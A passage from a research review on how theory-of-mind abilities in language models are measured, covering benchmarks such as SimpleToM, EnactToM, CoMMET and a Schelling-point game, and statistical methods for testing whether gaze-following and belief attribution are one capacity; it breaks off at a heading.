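Llama-2 70B nearly always predicted its opponent's next move correctly but chose its own moves almost at random. The review *Agentic Large Language Models* calls this the knowing-doing gap. It may arise partly because testers ask for the prediction in a separate prompt. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), for example, includes a prompt that asks only for the probability of each of the opponent's actions. The model's answer is not in its context when it later chooses a move, so it has to work out the prediction again.

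These models date from 2023, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The table-keeping program's success shows that beating this opponent does not require understanding minds. Riemer and colleagues accept this, because they use "theory of mind" to describe behaviour, whatever produces it.

### Naming a mental state and predicting behaviour

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, use a different distinction, in which explicit theory of mind is identifying someone's mental state and applied theory of mind is using it to predict or judge behaviour. Riemer and colleagues would therefore call a correct prediction of what someone will do "literal", while Gu and colleagues would call it "applied", so it's worth checking which distinction a reported gap refers to.

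SimpleToM consists of 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model must answer whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", which could act as surface cues. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

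| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 91.8% | 22.1% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

The scores far below 50% most likely come from the models' own knowledge of the mould. In another story, Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep a safe distance and call animal control. It gave the same answer after reasoning step by step, because it assumed in its reasoning that the neighbour knew or suspected there was a snake.

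In every story the character is unaware of the problem, so a model that always answers "no" would get full marks on the awareness question. The near-perfect scores are therefore weaker evidence than they look. This may be why Llama-3.2-1B scored 91.8% when the larger three-billion-parameter version scored 62.1%. The test needs stories in which Mary has looked inside the can, just as a false-belief test needs true-belief stories. The question about whether her choice was reasonable is also slightly ambiguous, since a reader who knows about the mould might take it to mean "was that a good thing to do?"

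The best evidence that larger models can infer what someone is aware of but fail to use it comes from reminders. Gu and colleagues put a model's own answer about awareness into the prompt before asking the other questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score then rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement. The reminder contained only Claude's own answer, although including it did hint that Mary's awareness mattered. GPT-4o also improved, but only to 42.2% on judgement.

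Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, repeated the test on three models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.4%, 28.9% and 26.2% on the three questions, whereas Gu and colleagues had reported 88.1%, 38.5% and 54.6%. The size of the gap evidently depends a good deal on how testers pose the questions and score the answers. A reminder raised Llama's score on behaviour from 28.9% to 63.2%. Giving it a related question with the answer filled in raised that score to 66.0% but lowered its judgement score to 14.0%, so a model can get better at one use of what it knows about someone while getting worse at another. Saxena and colleagues leave open whether the gap persists in the strongest models.

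### Choosing the same word

In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) describe the Epistemic Asymmetry Schelling Task (EAST), a game they developed at Google. Two players each have a profession and see the same four words, and they win if they choose the same word without communicating. They therefore need a Schelling point, an option people settle on because each expects the other to expect it. The game has no story whose plot a model might recognise.

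Suppose one player is a tailor, the other is a surgeon, and the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". According to Rocca and colleagues, the right choice depends on who knows whose profession:

| Who knows the other's profession | Both should choose | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | Stitches | It fits both professions and favours neither |
| Only the tailor | Scalpel | The surgeon's is the only profession that both players know |
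| Neither player | Bicycle | It has nothing to do with either profession |

When only the tailor knows his partner's profession, the surgeon has no reason to think of fabric, and "stitches" is just another medical word to her. But she knows that her partner knows she is a surgeon, so she can expect him to choose "scalpel". The tailor has to realise this and choose "scalpel" over "fabric" and "stitches", even though "stitches" fits both professions best.

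The game tests whether a model can keep the two players' knowledge separate and choose accordingly. It doesn't test whether the model can work out what each player can perceive, because each player learns from the prompt what the other knows.

Fourteen models played 90 games each, or 1,260 in all. Each model played with a copy of itself, using ten pairs of professions, the three versions of who knows what, and three prompts: one for an immediate answer, one for step-by-step reasoning, and one for reasoning about what the other player knew.

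Gemini 3.1 Pro often picked the wrong gaze target, but it and its partner almost always chose the expected word when one or both players knew. Most models did so in fewer than half of the games where both knew, and in about 20–30% of the games where only one did. When neither knew, nearly all of them failed unless the prompt told them to consider the other player's knowledge, and even with that prompt most succeeded in only 10–30% of games. Gemini 3.1 Pro also struggled without it.

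Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word in one game out of 16, or about 6%, so 20–30% is better than chance. But with ten pairs of professions, 20–30% is two or three pairs for each prompt.

### Why the contrast matters more than the total

Several strategies that ignore the partner's knowledge do well in some versions of the game:

| Strategy | Both know | Only the tailor knows | Neither knows |
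|---|---|---|---|
| Consider what the partner knows | Both say "stitches" | Both say "scalpel" | Both say "bicycle" |
| Choose the word that best fits the professions in the prompt | Both say "stitches" | "Stitches" and "scalpel" | "Fabric" and "scalpel" |
| Choose the word for one's own profession | "Fabric" and "scalpel" | "Fabric" and "scalpel" | "Fabric" and "scalpel" |
| Choose the odd one out | Both say "bicycle" | Both say "bicycle" | Both say "bicycle" |

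A model that only associates words with professions gets the expected result when both players know, because the prompt then mentions a tailor and a surgeon and "stitches" goes with both. It fails in the other two versions. If it scored 100%, 0% and 0%, its average would be 33%, the same as a model that scored 33% in each, so only the separate scores distinguish the two. The words and professions stay the same across the three versions, so a model that changes its choice in the right way must be responding to who knows what.

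Even a model that follows a rule such as "choose the word that fits the professions both players know" has to work out which professions those are, which requires separating its own knowledge from its partner's.

Two players who always chose the odd one out would win every game without considering anyone's knowledge. Rocca and colleagues therefore separate matches on the expected word from other matches. The results then depend on whether the expected word is the best choice, which is doubtful when neither player knows the other's profession. Players can see from the list alone that "stitches" goes with both "fabric" and "scalpel", so two sensible people might well both choose it instead of "bicycle". The researchers haven't yet tested people. Gemini 3.1 Pro also generated the word lists and graded the models' reasoning, so the game may suit its own associations unusually well.

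When only one player knew the other's profession, most failures came from the player in the tailor's position. The surgeon's task is easier, since a player who thinks only of her own profession will choose "scalpel" anyway. In these games, the models' written reasoning often misstated or ignored what the partner knew. One tailor wrote that the surgeon knew his profession, although the prompt had said the opposite. In many failed games, however, the models described both players' knowledge correctly and still chose different words, which is the gap between literal and functional theory of mind within a single answer.

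### Repeated games and fitted formulas

In a repeated game, a player can learn about an opponent from earlier rounds, but winning doesn't necessarily mean that the player has understood the opponent. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) uses a two-option game of hide-and-seek to measure separately whether the model predicts its opponent's action, whether it responds sensibly to its prediction, and how many points it gets. Two mistakes can cancel out. If a hider wrongly expects the seeker to go left and then hides on the left by mistake, the seeker will go right and miss her.

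In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried to infer players' strategies from their choices. They compared 251 people with 2,099 model agents, each a separate run of a language model. In the inspection game, the player is an employee who decides in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk. The employer, a computer program, decides at the same time whether to inspect. The employee does better by working when the employer inspects and shirking when it doesn't. The employer adapts to the employee's choices.

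The researchers fitted formulas to each group's choices, adjusting the numbers in each formula until its choices resembled the players' as closely as possible. The formulas correspond to increasingly sophisticated strategies:

- **Reward learning** favours whatever has paid off before and ignores the opponent.
- **Fictitious play** estimates from past rounds how likely the employer is to inspect, and responds to that.
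- **Influence play** also takes into account how the employee's own move will change what the employer expects, and so what he does next.

The last two differ by one term. In fictitious play, the employee updates her estimate of the chance that the employer will not inspect:

new estimate = old estimate + η × (what he did − old estimate),

where "what he did" is 1 if he didn't inspect and 0 if he did, and η sets how fast she learns. Influence play adds

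κ × (what she did − what he expected her to do),

where "what she did" is 1 for working and 0 for shirking, and κ sets how much weight she gives to his expectations. Suppose her estimate is 0.5, η is 0.3 and he doesn't inspect. Fictitious play raises the estimate to 0.65. Now suppose that κ is 0.1, that he thought she had a 0.2 chance of working, and that she shirked. Influence play lowers the estimate by 0.02 to 0.63, because he has just seen her shirk and is a little more likely to check next time.

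Some agents also had to predict the employer's move before choosing their own. The results were:

| Player | Average payoff per round | Best-fitting formula |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 27 | Influence play |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Influence play |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | Reward learning |
| GPT-4.1, predicting first | 27.8 | Influence play |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | Reward learning |
| DeepSeek, predicting first | 25.1 | Fictitious play |
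| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | No learning formula |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, predicting first | 22.4 | Influence play |

GPT-5's payoff did not differ significantly from people's. In rock, paper, scissors, however, GPT-5 outscored people against all three programs that they each played for 40 rounds. The programs reasoned to different depths about their opponent. People did somewhat worse as the programs became more sophisticated, whereas GPT-5 did better.

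The comparison favours the models in some ways. They had a list of the last ten rounds and no time limit, while people had to remember the rounds and choose within three or four seconds. GPT-5 may therefore have won partly because it had a better record of earlier rounds.

### What a good fit shows

A formula that fits well describes only a pattern of choices, so the last column of the table doesn't show what each player was thinking. Quite different processes can produce the same pattern, as psychologists found with chimpanzees.

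When Gemini 2.0 Flash had to predict the employer's move before choosing its own, the formula that best fitted its choices was influence play, the most sophisticated of the three. Yet its predictions were significantly worse than chance, and DeepSeek's were no better than chance. Both models still earned much more than they had without predicting, but accurate predictions can't explain the gain. DeepSeek had previously worked in only 1.4% of rounds and hardly ever changed its choice, so the new prompt may have helped mainly by getting it to change its choice more often.

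The best formula can also fit badly. Sohail and colleagues checked each winning formula by using it to simulate choices. The formula for people reproduced how often they worked, how often they switched and how much they earned. The formula for GPT-5 reproduced how often the model worked and how much it earned, but predicted switching in 42.6% of rounds, while GPT-5 had switched in 53.1%. Reward learning was the best formula for DeepSeek without predictions, but it predicted working in 66.2% of rounds, while DeepSeek had worked in 1.4%.

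In rock, paper, scissors, Sohail and colleagues also used a formula to estimate how often each player correctly adjusted to the opponent's depth of reasoning. This estimate did not correlate significantly with scores in any group. They acknowledge that they can't establish how the models reach their choices, partly because the developers don't release the models' inner workings.

How much a model benefits from identifying its opponent's strategy also depends on the game. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) reports that a model was more likely to choose the best action when it had identified the strategy correctly. This mattered more when the best action was to cooperate than when it was to defect, because the model tended to defect when uncertain.

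### Answering and acting on the same tasks

A fairer way to compare what a model says with what it does is to use the same situation for both. Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EnactToM*, placed several agents in a simulated house, gave each of them private information and limited the messages they could send. An agent might have to tell a partner something that the partner couldn't see from another room. At the end, the researchers checked whether the agents had completed the task, and asked them what their partners knew. Before using a task, they confirmed that agents who had all the private information could complete it, so that failures wouldn't come from poor navigation. Average success rates included the following:

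| Model | Standard tasks: completes them | Standard tasks: answers questions | Hard tasks: completes them | Hard tasks: answers questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

On the hard tasks, all four models answered questions far better than they acted, and none of the seven models in the study completed any task in all three attempts. But the program that wrote the hard tasks worked mostly from examples that strong models had failed to complete, so the low completion rates partly reflect how the researchers made the test. All four models answered questions about the hard tasks better than questions about the standard ones. On the standard tasks, both Gemini models acted better than they answered.

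*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reversed the false-belief test by requiring the model to give a character a particular belief, which it did by moving objects and sending people in and out of rooms. For example, to make Olivia believe that a clock is in the cupboard when it isn't, a model could put the clock there while she watches, send her out, and then take it away. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform the human participants. False beliefs were harder to produce than true ones for all six models and for the human participants.

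Each task also had a written version, in which the model read a story with the same outcome and answered questions about it. For the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs, the results can be paired:

| Model | Passed both | Only answered correctly | Only acted correctly | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 132 | 238 | 16 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 134 | 222 | 26 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 183 | 172 | 26 | 59 |
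| GPT-5 | 276 | 62 | 74 | 28 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly on 84% of these tasks but acted correctly on only 34%, so it often failed to act on what it knew. GPT-5 had similar averages for answers (77%) and actions (80%), but answering a task correctly only weakly predicted acting correctly on it. GPT-5 acted correctly on 82% of the tasks where it had answered correctly and on 73% of those where it had answered wrongly.

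Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents may make them better at tasks that involve acting. In the written version, GPT-5 also had to follow a story that someone else had chosen, however convoluted, whereas in the acting version it could choose the simplest plan that worked. Because the characters always did as they were told, a model could also have planned using only a rule that links people's behaviour to where they last saw things.

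## How to test whether two benchmark scores measure one capacity

Slater and colleagues could compare GPT-5's answers with its actions because both concerned the same 440 tasks. Comparing cue-following with belief attribution takes a similar pairing, and researchers first have to decide what they mean by the two going together. The four meanings that psychologists use for people have counterparts in models:

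| In people | In models |
|---|---|
| At the same moment | Within one test item: does a model that gets one question about a scene right also get the other right? |
| Across individuals | Across models: do models that follow gaze well also answer belief questions well? |
| In order of development | Across training: which ability appears first, and does improving one improve the other? |
| Across groups | Across types of model, such as text-only and vision-language models |

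Testing whether two scores correlate across models and testing whether training on one benchmark improves the other can give different results. Two scores might rise together because both improve with model size, even if training a model on one benchmark doesn't raise its score on the other.

### A scene with three places

Anna glances at a box, believes her key is in the drawer, and doesn't know that it is in her brother's coat. Suppose a vision-language model gets a picture of the glance and a written account of how the key got where it is. Different strategies would lead it to answer as follows:

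| Strategy | Where is she looking? | Where does she think the key is? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow her eyes, then work out what she knows | Box | Drawer |
| Follow her eyes for both questions | Box | Box |
| Give her belief for both questions | Drawer | Drawer |
| Give the key's real location for both questions | Coat | Coat |
| Follow her eyes, but assume she knows where the key is | Box | Coat |
| Assume she is looking at the key, but work out her belief | Coat | Drawer |

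Every strategy produces a different pair of answers, and a model that guesses gets both questions right in only one scene out of nine.

If a story has only two places, at least two of these must be the same: where Anna thinks the key is, where she looks, and where the key is. Suppose the key is in a coat but Anna thinks it is in a drawer. If she looks at the drawer, a model can get her belief right by naming the place she looks at. If she looks at the coat, a model that wrongly says she thinks the key is there may have named the place she looks at or reported where the key is. A tester could use both arrangements and compare the scores, but would have to assume that the model uses each strategy equally often in both.

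A test with three places still needs other controls. A model could guess "drawer" because keys are often kept in drawers, so each place should take each role equally often across the set. Some pictures should show Anna's head and eyes pointing at different things, or the first question may only test whether the model follows head direction. Even with these controls, a model can still answer "drawer" by applying the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, without inferring what Anna believes.

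Researchers can then check whether a model that gets one question right in a scene is more likely to get the other right too. Suppose a model gets the gaze question right in 60% of scenes and the belief question right in 80%. If the two were unrelated, it would get both right in 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of scenes. A figure well above 48% would suggest that the answers depend on something in common, although that could just be how clear each scene is.

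*Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) scored gaze and belief in a single game, MOSAIC. One agent knows which of two boxes holds a reward, and helps or misleads a second agent through its movements, gaze, facial expressions and speech. The researchers measured whether the first agent's gaze pointed towards the reward, whether the second agent's choice matched the first agent's gaze and movements, and whether the game ended as the agents' supposed beliefs would predict. They tested 11 vision-language models with at most 15 billion parameters. Most didn't produce gaze and movements that pointed consistently anywhere, and when they did give signals, the second agent generally didn't follow them.

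MOSAIC doesn't give a separate score for belief attribution, because the outcome depends on both agents. When the first agent is supposed to deceive the second, the expected outcome is that the second chooses the empty box. A second agent that saw through the deception would lower the score. With only two boxes, a model that always chooses the same box also gets the expected outcome about half the time, and several models did choose largely by position.

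### Asking one question can change the next answer

Asking both questions about Anna in one prompt can distort the results, as Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*. In their pictures, a director faces the model across a table of numbered blocks, and a partition hides the largest block from the director. When the director says "move the largest block", the model should choose the largest one that the director can see.

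Six GPT models chose the hidden block more often, by 12 to 88 percentage points, when they were first asked which blocks the director could see. Without that question, five of the six chose it in at most 7% of replies. The models mostly answered the first question correctly, so a tester who saw only the combined prompt would conclude that they knew what the director saw but failed to use that knowledge. Asking first how many blocks were on the table changed the rate by at most 5.4 points in the GPT models that got that question.

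In a similar task, *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. Its nine models moved the right block in 12.0% of cases without a preliminary question and 59.3% with one. A tester therefore can't correct for the effect by subtracting a standard amount.

Guo and colleagues think their visibility question led models to read "the largest block" as the largest from the models' own viewpoint. When the prompt stated that the director's words referred only to blocks the director could see, models correctly reported the director's view but chose the hidden block in fewer than 1% of replies. For Anna's scene, the safest method is to ask the gaze and belief questions in separate conversations and use a combined prompt only as an extra condition.

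### Two capacities in two formats

Researchers treat each model as one data point and calculate the correlation between scores on two tests. A single correlation is hard to interpret because tests also differ in format. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several capacities with each of several methods and arranging all the correlations in a grid called the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

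This invented grid covers belief attribution and cue-following, each measured with a text test and an image test. The figures in brackets are the tests' reliabilities.

| | Belief, text | Belief, image | Cue, text | Cue, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief, text | (0.90) | | | |
| Belief, image | 0.60 | (0.90) | | |
| Cue, text | 0.75 | 0.45 | (0.90) | |
| Cue, image | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.60 | (0.90) |

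Tests that share neither capacity nor format correlate at 0.45. Sharing a capacity raises this to 0.60, and sharing a format raises it to 0.75, so format explains more of the correlation than capacity does.

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), an ergonomics study, lists Campbell and Fiske's main criteria. Two tests of one capacity should correlate clearly above zero, and more strongly than tests that differ in both capacity and format. The invented grid meets both criteria, since tests of one capacity correlate at 0.60 and tests that differ in both correlate at 0.45. It fails a third criterion, that capacity should matter more than format.

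A researcher who used only the two text tests would find a correlation of 0.75 and might conclude that belief attribution and cue-following are nearly the same. One who compared the text belief test with the image cue test would find a correlation of 0.45 and might conclude that the two capacities are separate. Researchers could easily make the second mistake with most existing tests, because belief tests usually use stories and gaze tests usually use photographs.

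The text version of the cue test is the hardest to write because it mustn't name the target. It could state the angle of Anna's eyes and the positions of several objects, but this would cover only part of cue-following.

Real benchmarks can show format effects as large as the invented ones. Desai and colleagues took benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal and tried to predict how strongly each pair would correlate. Sharing an answer format (multiple choice, free text with an exact answer, or free text graded by a language model) was about twice as good a predictor as sharing a concept. When they reduced format to whether a language model graded the answers, sharing a concept no longer predicted a higher correlation. They also found that scores for gender bias and racial bias from the same benchmark agreed better than scores for gender bias from different benchmarks.

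In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023), experts and two GPT models rated texts for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The experts' coherence ratings correlated at 0.50 with GPT-3.5's ratings for coherence and at 0.53 with its ratings for relevance. Knowing which quality GPT-3.5 was asked to rate therefore didn't help predict which expert rating it would match.

A grid can compare formats other than text and images. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes grids for language models that compare direct, paraphrased and translated versions of a question. Giving the belief and gaze tests the same answer format would be a sensible first step. Otherwise, scores from a multiple-choice gaze test and a belief test graded by a language model could differ for reasons unrelated to either capacity.

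### Removing general ability

A model that is better at most things will probably do better on both tests. Partial correlation estimates how closely two scores agree among models of equal general ability. If b is the belief test, c the cue test and g a general score, then

partial correlation = (r_bc − r_bg × r_cg) / √((1 − r_bg²) × (1 − r_cg²)),

where r_bc is the correlation between b and c, and so on. Suppose the two tests correlate at 0.70 with each other, and at 0.80 and 0.85 with the general score. The top line is 0.70 − 0.68 = 0.02 and the bottom line is about 0.316, so the partial correlation is about 0.06. Nearly all of the apparent agreement came from general ability.

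The partial correlation of 0.06 doesn't establish that the two capacities are separate, because it is sensitive to small changes in the correlation between the tests. If the tests had correlated at 0.75 instead of 0.70, the partial correlation would have been 0.22. With 40 independent models, an observed correlation of 0.70 is compatible with true values from about 0.50 to 0.83.

The general score shouldn't include either of the two tests, and if it's unreliable, the calculation won't fully remove general ability. The calculation can also remove too much. If belief attribution and the general score both depend on keeping track of long texts, it will subtract part of the capacity the researcher wanted to measure.

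*AGC-Bench* (2026), for example, measured the creativity of 83 models in six domains and found that a single factor accounted for 81.5% of the variation. To check that this factor wasn't just general ability, the researchers removed the variation they could predict from each model's accuracy on unfamiliar letter puzzles, and the factor remained. But one kind of puzzle measures only part of general ability.

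*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that the dominant factor in language models' scores is largely a stand-in for size. It proposes a statistical model in which size influences capabilities, which in turn influence scores. This model fitted the data better than an ordinary factor model, and the dominant factor disappeared. Researchers can apply the same method to gaze and belief scores if they know the language models' sizes, which commercial developers often keep secret.

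With scores on individual questions, researchers can also fit a bifactor model, which *AI Cartography* (2026) describes as

score on a question = a × general ability + b × benchmark-specific ability + error,

where a and b are weights for that question. If the belief-specific part turned out to explain almost nothing, a separate belief score would add little. The model assumes that the general and specific parts are uncorrelated, which may not be true of real abilities.

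### Counting models

All these calculations treat models as independent, but many are related. The 41 models that Trott and colleagues tested came from only five families, and some pairs were the same model before and after it was trained to follow instructions.

For two unrelated scores and families of equal size, a rough estimate is

effective number = number of models / (1 + (m − 1) × s₁ × s₂),

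where m is the number of models per family, and s₁ and s₂ are the shares of the variation in each score that lie between families. Suppose there are 40 models in five families of eight, and family accounts for 70% of the variation in both scores. The effective number is 40 / (1 + 7 × 0.49), or about nine. A correlation among 40 independent models is statistically significant from about 0.31, but among nine it has to reach about 0.67.

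To account for this, Desai and colleagues repeatedly drew whole families at random from the 31 in their sample, recalculated the correlations each time, and used the spread of the results as the margin of error.

They also left out four benchmarks on which the best model did hardly better than the median one. If every model scores between 95% and 100%, the differences are mostly luck, and luck on one test doesn't correlate with luck on another. Scores near chance cause the same problem, as in the viewpoint benchmark, where none of the 37 models did better than guessing.

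Small samples make correlations unreliable even when the models are unrelated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of just 0.04 between a coding benchmark and a benchmark of hard general knowledge, and suggests that the two abilities are nearly independent. However, it required only five models with both scores to include a pair of benchmarks. With five models, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant.

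### Models with scores for both

A few models have published scores for both gaze and belief:

| Model | Following gaze in pictures | Answering written belief questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41% with three objects | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 44% on eight directions | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.5% on eight directions | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.4° average error | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.4° average error | 99% |

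These numbers come from three different gaze tests and three different belief tests, so correlating the columns would be meaningless. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took the same pair of tests. Gemini did better on both, but two models are too few to show whether the abilities are correlated. The comparison also pairs a gaze test that uses images with a belief test that uses text, so it can't separate the effect of capacity from the effect of format.

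The closest thing to a grid with real models is CoMMET, a benchmark that Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) based on a set of picture-book tasks for children. It has 591 illustrated stories, each told in several parts with questions along the way, and a model gets credit for a story only if it answers every question correctly. The text contains all the necessary information for 399 stories, and the model needs the pictures for the other 192. In one story, a child asks Grandpa for the big apple, but leaves hide the biggest one from him, so he picks the medium one.

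Some of the results were:

| | Belief (text only) | What someone perceives (text only) | What someone perceives (picture needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 55% | 43% | 19% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74% | 43% | 41% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 90% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 86% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 93% | 81% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96% | 100% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98% | 86% | 61% |
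| People | 84% | 88% | 69% |

Across the seven models, the belief scores correlate at 0.97 with the picture scores in the last column. The two perception scores, which are supposed to measure the same thing in different formats, correlate at only 0.76. This pattern fails Campbell and Fiske's criteria, under which two measures of the same thing should correlate more strongly than measures of different things.

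However, each model's score in the middle column is based on about 21 stories, so getting one more or one fewer right changes the score by nearly five points. Seven models are also too few for a grid like this. Removing the two Llama models lowers the correlation between the perception scores from 0.76 to −0.15, while the other correlation hardly changes. In addition, CoMMET tests perceptual access, such as whether leaves block someone's view, rather than whether a model can follow a person's eyes to a target.

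### What an uneven profile shows

GPT-5.4 got 96% of the belief stories right but only 54% of the perception stories that needed a picture. A developer who had tested it only on the belief stories could easily have overestimated how well it would do on the picture stories. The picture stories may simply be harder, so the gap doesn't show that GPT-5.4 has two separate capacities. People also did worse on the picture stories, although by a smaller margin.

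A reversal between two models, where one scores higher on belief and the other scores higher on gaze, is stronger evidence of separate capacities because a difference in difficulty can't explain both results. Neuropsychologists use the same logic when one patient has lost the ability to do one task but can still do a second, and another patient has lost the second but can still do the first.

In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested 230 models on 12 abilities and found that some models ranked in opposite orders on different abilities. GPT-4o scored 43% on taking another person's perspective and 85% on understanding intentions, whereas InternVL3-78B-Instruct scored 71% and 34%.

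That looks like good evidence of separate abilities, but the models fall into two distinct groups. Of the 30 models whose scores the paper lists in full, seven scored at least 54% on perspectives and at most 35% on intentions. The other 23 all scored at least 51% on intentions, and only one of them exceeded 45% on perspectives. If the two abilities varied independently, more models would fall in between. The seven come from several developers, so the split could come from a difference in how the researchers ran or scored them. Researchers should rule that out before drawing conclusions about the models' abilities.

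Two theory-of-mind tests can also disagree with each other. Zhang, Sun and colleagues gave their nine models a second task, describing short animations in which two triangles appear to coax or trick each other. Gemini 3.0 Pro was the only model that did well at moving blocks without a preliminary question, scoring 12 out of 12. But all nine models described the triangles' movements as less intentional than typical adults do, and the model closest to adults on this task did badly with the blocks. If two theory-of-mind tests disagree this much, a disagreement between one of them and a gaze test is weak evidence that the gaze test measures a separate capacity.

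### Training one ability and testing the other

Correlations can't show whether one ability helps produce the other. A more direct method is to improve a model's gaze-following and see whether its belief scores change, then improve a second copy's belief reasoning and see whether its gaze-following scores change. No published study appears to have done either.

Researchers have carried out half of each experiment. Wang and colleagues roughly halved the gaze error of Qwen3-VL-8B with extra training, but didn't test the trained model on beliefs. They did test transfer between two kinds of gaze task. Adding questions about social gaze to the training barely changed the model's error at finding gaze targets in one set of photographs, which was 14.7° with the questions and 14.4° without them. So training on one task doesn't necessarily improve performance even on a closely related one, although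 a model that has already had a lot of gaze training may have little left to gain.

In *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a short rule before answering questions about belief stories. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while she is busy. A suitable rule would be that if Noor believes the pitcher holds oat milk, she will use it for the latte. Average accuracy on four sets of belief stories rose from 45.5% to 74.2%, compared with 67.0% for models trained to reason freely.

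These models take only text, so they couldn't have taken a gaze test on photographs. The reward also depended on the answer and the format, not on whether the rule made sense, and the test and training stories came from the same four sets. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found that shortcuts alone can give up to 99% accuracy on theory-of-mind training tasks, and that belief questions are especially vulnerable to them. If belief training only teaches a shortcut, a failure to improve gaze-following is not evidence about belief attribution. Researchers should check the trained model on altered stories first.

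A full experiment would train several copies of one vision-language model, one on gaze, one on belief stories, and others on unrelated questions with the same input and answer formats. It would then give every copy a gaze test, a written belief test and a belief test in pictures.

For the gaze-trained copy, the written belief test matters more than the picture test, which may itself involve following cues. Better gaze-following could therefore raise the picture score even if the two capacities were entirely separate. If the gaze-trained copy improved more on written stories than the control copies did, that would be better evidence that gaze-following and belief attribution share something. If neither kind of training improved the other ability, that would favour separate capacities, provided each had clearly improved the ability it targeted.

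Researchers could also test copies of a model saved during its original training, as Rivière and colleagues did for belief and event-tracking. A correlation between the two scores across these copies would be weak evidence of a single capacity, since most abilities improve with training, just as children's height and vocabulary both increase with age. It would be more informative to check the order in which the abilities appear and whether sudden improvements coincide.

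Comparing different types of model is easier but proves less. A text-only model can answer belief questions without seeing anyone's eyes, and a specialised gaze model can find what a person is looking at without being able to answer questions. This shows that separate systems can do the two tasks, but not whether a model that does both uses the same mechanism for each. It would be more useful to compare a language model with a vision-language model built from it, and see whether learning to use images changed the answers to the same written belief questions.

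### If one general factor predicts both

In factor analyses, one general factor often explains most of the differences between models' scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. If this factor predicts both gaze and belief scores, separate tests may seem unnecessary.

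The number of factors depends on the tests and the method. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explained almost 70% of the variation, but that up to three were stronger than random data would produce. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found only one using the same kind of check, but concluded that tests of a benchmark's structure and tests of what it predicts give conflicting results. A factor analysis also can't reveal a separate gaze ability if none of the benchmarks involve gaze. Li and colleagues found that tasks about other people's viewpoints correlated only weakly with the more advanced abilities, and that larger models did slightly worse on these tasks.

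Even a perfect correlation wouldn't make separate scores redundant, because correlation doesn't depend on how high the scores are. CoMMET's belief scores rank the seven models almost exactly as its picture scores do, but Claude Opus 4.7, the best on both, gets 98% on belief and 61% on pictures. Someone who needs a model to judge what a person can see would want to know the picture score. A formula could predict it from the belief score, but only with enough data from similar models measured on both.

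Such a formula can also stop working when developers change how they train models, because extra training may improve one ability and not the other. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* reports that, after further training, older open models improved at reading comprehension but tended to become less accurate on the harder theory-of-mind tasks.

The objection holds for one use of the scores, ranking models. If a well-filled grid shows that the gaze-specific and belief-specific parts add almost nothing, one score is enough for that purpose.

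### What a benchmark report should state

A report that compares cue-following with belief attribution should state:

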